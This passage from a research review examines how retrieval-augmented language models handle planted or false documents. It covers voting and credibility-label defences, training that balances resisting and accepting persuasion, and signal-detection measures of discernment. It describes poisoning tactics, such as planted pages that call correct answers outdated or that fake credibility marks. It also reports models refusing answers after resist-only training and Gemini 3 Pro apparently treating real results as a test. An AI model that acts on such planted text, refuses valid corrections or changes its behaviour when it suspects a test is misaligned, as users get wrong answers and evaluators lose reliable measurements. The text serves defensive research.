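Shen and colleagues prove that, with up to a fifth of the documents planted, the probability of choosing a set without any planted text approaches 1 as the number of documents grows. The proof requires a very accurate contradiction checker. With eight genuine documents, for instance, the checker must report false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of pairs. Their checker gets about 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong, though not all of those errors are false contradictions.

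Researchers disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that a high rank is hard to fake because search engine developers have spent decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't treat rank as reliable because attackers can manipulate it. How far to trust a ranking probably depends on the query, since a high rank is hard to get for a popular search but easy for one that almost nobody makes, as the hot-dog article showed.

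For larger searches, Shen and colleagues have the model answer from 20 random pairs of documents, with higher-ranked documents more likely to appear. At their settings, the document ranked 50th has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any pair, so the model would almost never see an attack or a correction placed there. An attack at that rank left accuracy on RealtimeQA unchanged and lowered it by less than three points on Natural Questions, though scores for biographies fell by up to seven points.

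### When the minority is right

Suppose a search for a company's chief executive returns ten pages. Nine are profiles from last year that name the previous chief executive, and the tenth is this morning's announcement of her successor. RobustRAG would count nine votes for the old name and one for the new. ReliabilityRAG would keep the nine profiles because they don't contradict each other, and RAGSentinel would probably discard the announcement as an outlier. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG would consult the model's memory, which also contains the old name.

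Weighting the votes by source doesn't solve the problem either. If the announcement is right 99% of the time and each profile 80%, the nine profiles together still outweigh the announcement, 12.5 to 4.60.

It is a mistake to treat the profiles as evidence about today. Last year's profiles would have given the same name whether or not the company was going to replace her this morning, so their likelihood ratio on that question is 1. The answer depends on how likely a change was since the profiles appeared and how reliable the announcement is. If the prior probability of a change was 5%, the announcement raises it to 84%.

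A system should therefore compare pages' dates before it counts how many pages support each answer, and treat older pages as evidence only of what was true when they appeared. The dates have to come from a record that the page's author can't edit, because CorruptRAG's planted texts also present the correct answer as outdated. When a planted page really is new, its date won't reveal that it was planted, so the system has to trust the company's own website over an unknown one.

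Estimating reliability from agreement is also harder with breaking news. Hwang and colleagues tested their method on claims by two politicians and on posts from an account that shares breaking news, using Google News to check them. The method correctly classified 95% of one politician's claims and 93% of the other's, but only 80% of the breaking-news posts, because fewer sources had covered them.

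## Training models to weigh evidence by credibility

Filters, votes and labels leave the model unchanged, so a model that ignores credibility labels will keep ignoring them. Training could teach it to use such cues by changing its parameters. But what a model learns depends on its training examples, and most of the datasets researchers have built so far teach a narrower skill than judging sources.

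### What the training examples need

During training, a model tends to learn the simplest behaviour that scores well, so the examples have to include cases where each simple behaviour fails.

| Prior answer | Document | Best response | Habit that would score just as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | False | Keep the answer | Ignoring every document |
| Wrong | True | Adopt the document's answer | Accepting every document |
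| Right | True | Keep the answer, with more confidence | Either |
| Wrong | False | Express doubt | Neither |

Training on equal numbers of cases where the model should accept a document's claim and cases where it should reject it keeps the model from learning to always do one or the other. But if the documents carry no information about their sources, the model can only learn to compare how plausible the competing answers seem.

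To learn about sources, a model needs training data with credibility cues that predict accuracy. The same claim should appear with different sources, so that the model can't rely on the claim alone, and each source should be wrong as often as its cue implies. If sources labelled "high" credibility are always right in training, the best strategy is to follow the label every time. But in use, those sources may be right only 80% of the time. If one of them contradicts an answer that the model is 95% sure of on a yes/no question, the odds favour the model's answer by 19 to 4. A model that follows the label will be wrong in about five of six such cases.

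If a right answer earns the same score whether the model was 51% or 99% sure, the model also has no incentive to learn how far new evidence should shift its confidence. Training it to state accurate probabilities, as Igoe and colleagues did with Ibis0, would provide that incentive.

### Credibility marks that measure relevance

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to read documents that carry a mark such as "High credibility of text". They call this credibility-aware generation, and they built the training examples in three steps:

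1. A search program scores how well each document or sentence matches the question, and the researchers convert the scores to high, medium or low.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the marked documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to the marks.
3. The model in training learns to produce that explanation from the question and the marked documents.

The researchers say the set has about 15,000 examples, but the datasets they list add up to 27,440, or 14,888 without the medical set PubmedQA.

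In training, "high credibility" means only that a text matches the question. A planted document written to match a question would get the highest credibility rating. Wan and colleagues had already found that models give too much weight to relevance, and this training could make that worse.

Dates and sources enter only in the test. There, relevance *R* and source reliability *S* each run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), *T* is the document's age, and the mark is

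credibility = min( max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S )

A language model chooses the threshold for each question, between one week and six months. If the threshold is a month, a highly relevant article from a reputable site gets a 2 instead of a 3 when it is seven weeks old. A fake article has an *S* of 1, so it always gets a low mark. The formula also gives a low mark to a reliable article on the wrong subject, so separate marks for relevance and credibility would be better.

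The test closest to judging sources has 480 multiple-choice news questions, with real articles and fake articles that language models wrote. These are the shares of correct answers when three quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| ChatGPT, told to reason about credibility | – | 45.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
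| LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, credibility training | – | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B, credibility training | – | 61.3% |

Pan and colleagues report large gains for their trained models over the originals, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without marks or explanations, produced most of LLaMA's gain. Credibility training added another six points, or about two if ordinary fine-tuning reached 42%, as the paper's appendix reports. With only a prompt, ChatGPT did slightly better than the trained LLaMA model. Mistral's result is much stronger, but the researchers don't report ordinary fine-tuning for it.

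The marks in this test also seem flawed. If every fake has a low mark, discarding the documents with low marks should leave only real news. But ChatGPT then answered only 29.1% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps many real articles had low marks for relevance and were discarded too.

The trained models relied on the marks. On questions that require combining several facts, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 62.6% when the researchers gave a high mark to exactly the passages that support the answer. Such marks reveal where the answer is, so this result shows how closely the model follows marks but provides little evidence about credibility.

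### Training to resist, to accept, or both

Persuasion-balanced training is the clearest demonstration that a training set needs both kinds of case. For this method, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, to claim expertise, to agree where possible or never to give in. The result is a tree of possible conversations, and each reply gets a score:

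score = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that follow from it

A right answer that leads to two more right answers scores 3, while a reply that gives in to a mistake and leads to no right answers scores 0. The researchers paired replies to the same message and trained models to make the higher-scoring one more probable. In some pairs the higher-scoring reply keeps a right answer, and in others it gives up a wrong one. The balanced training used equal numbers of both kinds, while two comparison models were each trained on only one kind. The whole training set had just 3,554 pairs.

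The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs. The first column comes from a test in which an opponent argues for a false answer over several rounds. The other columns come from new debates, half of which challenge a right answer and half correct a wrong one.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
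| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training produced the model with the worst overall accuracy, although it scored best in the first column. The model accepted fewer than one in seven corrections and kept right answers no more often than the original model did. In some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions, which may partly explain its low misinformation rate.

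The same thing happened when the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to every answer. The original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model barely changed its answers, but its accuracy before the challenge was only 43.9%. The accuracy of the model trained on both kinds of pair stayed at about 73%.

Resist-only training had the expected trade-off in the two smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B kept right answers 54.7% of the time, up from 27.1%, but accepted corrections 19.4% of the time, down from 59.2%. Balanced training raised the rate of keeping right answers to 61.7% and left the rate of accepting corrections almost unchanged at 60.2%.

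However, the balanced models learned only part of what a vigilant reader does. They check the content of a claim but not the credibility of the speaker. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This is to be expected, because the other speaker in the training data is an unnamed agent without a track record. A model trained this way could also be badly wrong about news from after its training cutoff, because it would judge that news by its own outdated probabilities.

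### Rewarding selective use of search results

Retrieved documents often mix sound and unsound material, and a model should use only the sound material. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with 1,300 questions. Each question comes with the evidence needed to answer it, plus contamination such as a wrong summary, outdated information, advice to reject everything, or an instruction aimed at the model.

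In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, eight in this case, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. Apart from a penalty for long responses, an attempt scored as follows:

- 1 for a correct and complete answer that adopts none of the contamination
- −1 for adopting any contamination, or for not using the search tool
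- 0 for anything else, including a refusal to answer

This scoring could encourage blanket scepticism. On the test questions, the original model would have scored 1 in 22.5% of cases and −1 in 72.6%, an average of about −0.5, whereas refusing every question would have scored 0. The trained models didn't drift towards refusal in 130 rounds of updates, but they might in a longer run. Giving unjustified refusals a negative score would reduce the risk.

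| Measure (325 test questions) | Original | Rule-based scoring | Scoring by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no contamination | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Correct and complete | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Adopted contamination | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Followed a planted instruction | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe the gains as modest. None was statistically significant after they corrected for nine comparisons, and resistance to planted instructions didn't improve.

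The original model may also have been better at this than the first row suggests. It answered 276 questions correctly, but 203 of those answers counted as failures because a forbidden phrase appeared in the response or the reasoning before it. The scoring program ignores such a phrase only if a word like "not" or "false" is close by, so a model that quotes a false claim and rejects it two sentences later would fail. Training on this score could teach a model to avoid mentioning bad evidence, which a user might well want to know about.

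The contamination varies in content but includes no named sources or records. Even a large improvement would have shown only that the model could spot suspect passages, not that it could weigh an honest report from a weak source.

### When the right behaviour is too rare to learn

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does now and then. To find out how often is enough, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used a game in which they could calculate the ideal choice. A key normally opens a locked chest on 80% of tries. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and a hammer always does. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

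0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games, played by a program that picked the hammer with this probability. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models became less likely to change course on weak evidence and more likely to on strong evidence, so rewarding success doesn't necessarily make a model underreact or overreact to all evidence. However, their choices no longer matched the true probabilities, because a win earned the same reward regardless of how uncertain it had been.

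The result was very different when the original games rarely showed a timely switch to the hammer. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch rarer still. What predicted success was the expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that switched in time and won. If a single attempt does so with probability *q* and each group has *N* attempts, a group contributes

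1 − (1 − q)^N

to the total. A run had even odds of learning the switch when the total was about 35, and a nine in ten chance when it was about 80.

Suppose a model accepts a surprising but true report in only one of 10,000 attempts. With attempts in groups of eight, it would need almost 44,000 groups on average to accept the report 35 times. The threshold for a large language model could be very different from 35, since the models studied had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words, and their evidence was their own failures rather than anyone's testimony. The threshold also changed with the training settings. Even so, a developer can measure how often a model responds correctly before paying for a long run.

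If a model almost never shows the right behaviour, there are ways to make training more likely to work. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. Another option is to start with written examples of the right behaviour, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did before their preference training. Rarity can't explain the small gains in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because their model already succeeded on more than a fifth of the test questions.

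### Does rewarding faithfulness teach credulity?

Some developers reward a model for staying close to the supplied text, which suits tasks where the text is authoritative. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, did this for heart diagnoses from hospital records and for bar exam questions. Their reward has three parts:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × support

The format score is 1 if the response has the required structure. The correctness score ranges from 0 to 1. For the support score, a separate model compares the response's reasoning with each piece of evidence and takes the strongest result. The scale runs from 0 (contradicted) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (fully supported).

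Training with the new reward raised Llama 3.2 3B's score for its top three diagnoses from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence from 31.8% to 61.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the diagnosis score, to 49.1, but it lowered the measure of support from 47.6 to 36.5, whereas the new reward raised it to 78.2. On the legal questions, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that the evidence supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

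However, the reward has no term for whether the evidence is true. If the only relevant document is false, it works out like this:

| Response | Format | Correctness | 2 × support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that follows the document | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Right answer that the document contradicts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the training set included false documents, this reward would therefore teach the model to believe them. Giving support a weight below 1 would make the right answer score higher. When all the documents are true, following the evidence usually leads to the right answer, so the model gets no practice at telling the two apart. The labels Tamo and colleagues use for their results have the same limitation. They call a correct answer that the evidence contradicts a "lucky guess", although the model may have been right to reject a false document.

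*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows more clearly how far a model can learn to accept what it reads. The researchers wanted models to treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as something they already knew, so that safety testers could place a model in an invented situation. They wrote thousands of false facts, generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed each fact was true, and trained Qwen3-8B on the documents with the matching fact in the tag.

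The habit extended to false facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions about these facts, the rate at which the model treated them as true rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000. Part of the rise came from the model crediting the prompt less often, because an answer that credited the prompt did not count as treating the fact as true. A smaller experiment with 40 training facts measured the two effects separately. The share of answers that used the false fact rose from 30% to 57%, and the share that used it without mentioning the prompt rose from 8% to 32%.

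Tying credulity to a tag could be useful if only trusted software can write in the tag, but the credulity can spread to prompts without the tag. Models trained only on documents still asserted the false facts at a rate of 0.56 when the prompt had no tag. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data and using a low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, largely prevented this. The researchers regard the method as a research tool, not as something for deployed models.

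None of this shows that rewarding faithfulness in ordinary products has made models credulous. A developer who uses such a reward could check by giving the model false documents and asking it what is true, rather than what is in the documents.

### New sources, new topics and label words

A model that has learned discernment should be able to apply it to sources and subjects that weren't in its training, but the existing results are mixed. Balanced persuasion training on trivia also helped when a strong and a weak model had to agree on answers to commonsense questions. Before the training, the pair's accuracy was 5.3 points lower when the strong model went first, and afterwards the order changed it by only 0.8 points. But on questions about common misconceptions, the same training raised the rate at which Mistral 7B adopted misinformation from 31% to 55%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate also rose, from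 33% to 45%, though that is within the variation between runs.

Pan and colleagues present their results on outdated and fake news as transfer, because the training marks reflected only relevance. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to favour any text preceded by the word "high", regardless of what was rated high. This may suit someone who has a dependable way to assign marks, but it doesn't enable the model to judge credibility. It also creates a weakness, because the marks are ordinary words and a planted page could begin with "High credibility of text" too. To prevent this, the marks would have to go in a part of the prompt that text from web pages can't enter.

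Testers can check what a model has learned by swapping the "high" and "low" credibility labels on a true and a false document, then replacing the labels with a record such as "right in 45 of 50 checked reports". If the swap reverses nearly every answer and the record has no effect, the model has learned to follow the label words. For a fair test, the records should not appear in the training examples.

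Most of these training sets can't be used to test whether this kind of training carries over to unfamiliar sources, because they contain no sources with different track records. Schuster and colleagues came closer by training a model to ignore repetition with newspapers and people as the sources, then testing it with government agencies and social media users. A fuller test would hold out whole types of source, such as all trade magazines, as well as whole subjects and some of the wording used for the cues.

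### Who decides which sources are credible

Whoever assigns the credibility labels decides what the model will accept, and in Pan and colleagues' system that is the builder. They suggest giving a company's private data more credibility than public data, which may be sensible for questions about the company's own stock but much less so for complaints about its products. They also suggest giving more credibility to documents that match a user's search history or profile. This is harmless for restaurant recommendations, but preferences need a separate label from credibility, because otherwise someone who had read a lot about a false cancer cure could find articles promoting it marked as highly credible.

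Labels can be unintentionally biased. In the news test, language models wrote the fake articles and journalists wrote the real ones, so training on similar data could teach a model to treat machine-written text as false. Pan and colleagues cite research that found this bias in fake-news detectors, and other research on the biases of crowd workers who check facts.

Ratings of news sites have a different weakness because raters may know little about small outlets or those in other languages. Suppose two equally large groups of outlets both have a "low" label, but one group is right 85% of the time on yes/no questions and the other only 50%. A model that learns the average for the label will treat both as right 67.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The correct ratios are 5.7 and 1, so the model will give the accurate outlets too little weight and the others too much. A developer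 can detect this by checking a sample of claims from each group against known answers. For the same reason, labels based on checked claims in a particular subject are safer than labels based on general reputation.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when the model reads credibility labels from the prompt, because the operator can change an outlet's rating in a table, and users or the outlet itself can inspect it. If the model has instead learned in training to distrust the outlet's name, that judgement is stored in its parameters, where it is hard to inspect, and reversing it may take another round of training.

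## Judging whether a fix improved discernment or only added scepticism

After a developer rewrites a prompt, adds a filter or retrains a model, the model often accepts fewer falsehoods. This alone is little evidence of better discernment, because a model that ignored every document would accept none. The developer also needs to measure how often the model still accepts valid corrections, and to interpret the two rates together.

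### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Suppose a tester contradicts a model's earlier answers, sometimes with valid corrections and sometimes with false claims. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of valid corrections the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false claims it accepts.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions from uncertain evidence, assumes that each claim looks more or less convincing to the model, and that the model accepts any claim above a cut-off known as the criterion. True claims look more convincing on average, but some false ones look better than some true ones. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. More discernment means a higher d′, while more scepticism means only a higher criterion, *c*:

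d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. A model that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 40% of false claims has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09.

| Model | Valid corrections accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
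| With a sceptical prompt | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With better discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ignores every claim | 0% | 0% | 0 | very high |

The sceptical prompt halves the rate of accepted falsehoods, just as better discernment does, so a test that contained only false claims couldn't distinguish them. But the model with the prompt is merely harder to move. (The last row needs an adjustment because z(0%) is minus infinity. Researchers usually add half a claim to the number accepted and one to the total, which gives a d′ of 0 if there are equally many true and false claims.)

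Subtracting the acceptance rate for false claims from the rate for valid corrections can show an improvement in discernment that didn't happen. A model that accepts 95% of valid corrections and 71% of false claims has a d′ of 1.09. If a warning moves those rates to 80% and 40%, the gap grows from 24 points to 40, but d′ is still 1.09, so the model is no better at telling the claims apart. Higham, a psychologist who studies misinformation, has a similar objection to comparing average ratings of true and false claims, because where people set their criteria can distort the comparison.

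The d′ formula assumes that true and false claims vary equally in how convincing they look. If they don't, a shift in the criterion alone can change d′. When the model gives ratings or probabilities, a tester can avoid this assumption by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. A d′ of 1.09 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78.

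Another check is to give the original model increasingly strong warnings and plot *H* against *F* for each. If the new method falls on the same curve, a plain warning would have worked just as well.

### When more scepticism pays

Whether a higher criterion helps depends on how many incoming claims are false:

total errors = (share false × F) + (share true × (1 − H))

| Model | 5% of claims false | 50% false | 80% false |
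|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 30% | 36% |
| With a sceptical prompt | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| With better discernment | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ignores every claim | 95% | 50% | 20% |

When 5% of the claims are false, the sceptical prompt nearly doubles the number of errors. At 50% the number stays the same, and at 80% it falls considerably, though ignoring every claim would reduce it further. A benchmark full of planted documents can therefore give a higher score to a change that would do harm in ordinary use.

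One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. If 5% of claims are false, the prompt reduces overall harm only if accepting a falsehood is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a valid correction. That could well be true when the falsehood is a fake bank-account number, but it is very unlikely when it is a wrong date in a quiz.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when models had to decide whether to use a tool. Of two small models, gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool and Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions, but their balanced accuracy was nearly equal (0.65 and 0.64). The researchers then trained four models to act more readily, which lowered the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready.

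### What happened when people trained to spot fake news

Psychologists have argued over the same problem in games that teach people to recognise misinformation. In *Bad News*, players act as fake-news producers and win followers with techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. Early studies found that players believed false posts less afterwards, and concluded that the games worked.

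Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies using ratings of both true and false items. The table gives some of their results. Their measure of response bias runs from −1 (rating everything true) to 1 (rating everything false).

| Group | People | AUC before → after | Response bias before → after |
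|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News* players, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Control group, 2020 | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players, 2021 | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Players mostly became more suspicious of all news. *Go Viral!* players got better at telling true news from false, but the control group improved almost as much, so most of the gain probably came from rating items a second time. The gain in the 2019 study was statistically reliable but small, and the study had no control group. The researchers invented its false headlines, while the true ones had been major news.

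Four student teams then repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true posts. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and 0.51 for true ones, and that AUC didn't improve.

An earlier study in India found a much clearer improvement, but its participants rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly. A developer who tests a model on different questions before and after a fix could be misled in the same way.

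The dispute isn't over. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without adding scepticism. Co-author Sander van der Linden helped develop *Bad News*, and Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the analysis as a reply from the method's proponents using their own experiments. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the analysis, and pooling makes small gains easier to detect. But pooling can't remove a flaw that several of the experiments share, such as true headlines that were easier to judge than the false ones.

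Training design may also matter. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* reports that games with added feedback exercises improved discernment more than the games alone, mainly because people got better at recognising real news.

### Model studies that report both rates

Few studies of language models calculate d′ for accepted corrections, but some publish the rates needed to calculate it. The balanced persuasion training that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B raised its d′ from about 0.4 to 1.3. The rates Wu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o in 2024 (it accepted 61% of false documents and at most 96% of correct ones) give a d′ of up to 1.5 and a criterion of about −1. On those figures, GPT-4o could distinguish correct documents from false ones fairly well, but its threshold for accepting either was far too low.

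*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* describes one of the better tests of a prompt, because the test measured belief in both true and false claims. Answering as simulated American adults, GPT-4o-mini rated the believability of 280 claims about events after its training cutoff on a scale from 1 to 7. Some prompts included a briefing on common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear, and a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false.

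The briefing with the reminder raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average for false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. AUC rose from 0.68 to about 0.81, so the briefing improved discernment and didn't just add scepticism. A simple prompt to consider accuracy left the gap between the two averages unchanged.

Adding the reminder to the briefing widened that gap from 1.61 to 2.06 points but left AUC about the same. GPT-4o-mini spread its ratings further apart without ranking the claims any better, which is why Higham's objection matters in practice.

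The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims for which the model reported no factual basis, the briefing without the reminder lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and didn't lower its rating of false ones. With the reminder, its average rating rose for true claims and fell for false ones. Testing only GPT-4o-mini would not have revealed this.

Changing the criterion can widen an existing gap between groups, but under the standard model it can't create one if the language model treats the groups identically. So the gap that Pradhan and Goley's checklist opened in Opus 4.5 suggests some added discernment.

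### A test set for judging a fix

A useful test set needs cases that expose each way of scoring well without discernment:

| What to include | Habit it exposes |
|---|---|
| True and false claims about the same questions | Switching whenever the model is unsure |
| The same claims from strong and weak sources | Ignoring the source |
| Surprising truths, including recent events | Rejecting whatever sounds unlikely |
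| A planted text alone, then beside one to four true texts | Ignoring contrary evidence |
| Several wordings, with the options in each order | Answering according to the format |

The first row addresses a flaw in the usual comparison. Valid corrections can only follow wrong answers, and testers usually present false claims after right ones. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a model that switches whenever it is unsure can appear discerning without considering the evidence. If it is unsure of 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, its d′ will be 1.05. Testers can avoid this by taking questions the model gets wrong and offering the right answer in one conversation and a different wrong answer in another.

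Crossing claims with sources, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did, shows whether the source affects the answer, but it also means that the source gives no information about which claims in the test are true. Suppose a model ignores the content of claims and accepts 90% of those from strong sources and 30% of those from weak ones. In a fully crossed set, it accepts 60% of both true and false claims, so its d′ is 0. If each type of source supplies half the claims, and strong sources are right 90% of the time and weak ones 50%, the same model accepts 69% of true claims and 40% of false ones, for a d′ of 0.74. Testers therefore need a crossed set to measure the influence of the source, and a second set in which sources are right as often as they would be in use.

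The set of claims also has to be large enough. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies how a model assesses damaged buildings, treats a change as a pure shift of criterion if d′ moves by no more than 0.10 while *c* moves by more than that. With 200 true and 200 false claims, the margin of error for a change in d′ is about ±0.37 at the rates in the first table. A set that size is large enough to detect a rise from 1.09 to 1.68, but narrowing the margin to ±0.10 would take about 2,800 claims of each kind. Using the same claims before and after the fix usually narrows the margin, so fewer are needed.

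Some of the claims should be hard. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from ones they had been given. Every model recognised all of its own pairs, so differences in d′ between the models reflected only their false alarms.

### Results that can mislead

When a test forces a model to choose between two answers, the result may reflect a habit of answering rather than discernment. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether people or AI had written various texts, and found that their choices often depended on the order of the options. Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that "No" meant the model should act, and found that four of the 16 models they checked had seemed cautious mainly because they preferred the word "No". A tester can check for such habits by asking both "Is this claim true?"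 and "Is this claim false?", and can offer "undecided" as a third option.

Refusals should be recorded in a separate column. If the original model in the first table started refusing half of all questions at random, it would accept 20% of false claims instead of 40%, which looks like a success. But it would also accept only 40% of valid corrections, and its d′ would fall from 1.09 to 0.59. Tan and colleagues guard against this by requiring a defence to keep accuracy above a set minimum.

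A cue may also predict the truth only within the test. In the playbook study, GPT-4o wrote all 240 false claims, while the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The claims were similar in length, but part of the improvement could still have come from recognising machine-written text. Having the same model write both the true and the false claims would remove that cue. The tester can also train a simple classifier on the wording alone, as Dong and colleagues did, and check that it does no better than chance on new items.

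Finally, a model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated genuine search results as part of a test, and any model has good reason to be suspicious when half the documents in a set are false. Its criterion for accepting claims might then be much higher in the test than in ordinary use. To check, the tester can hide a few false claims among many true ones in routine tasks, such as preparing a briefing, and compare the acceptance rates for true and false claims with those from the original test.
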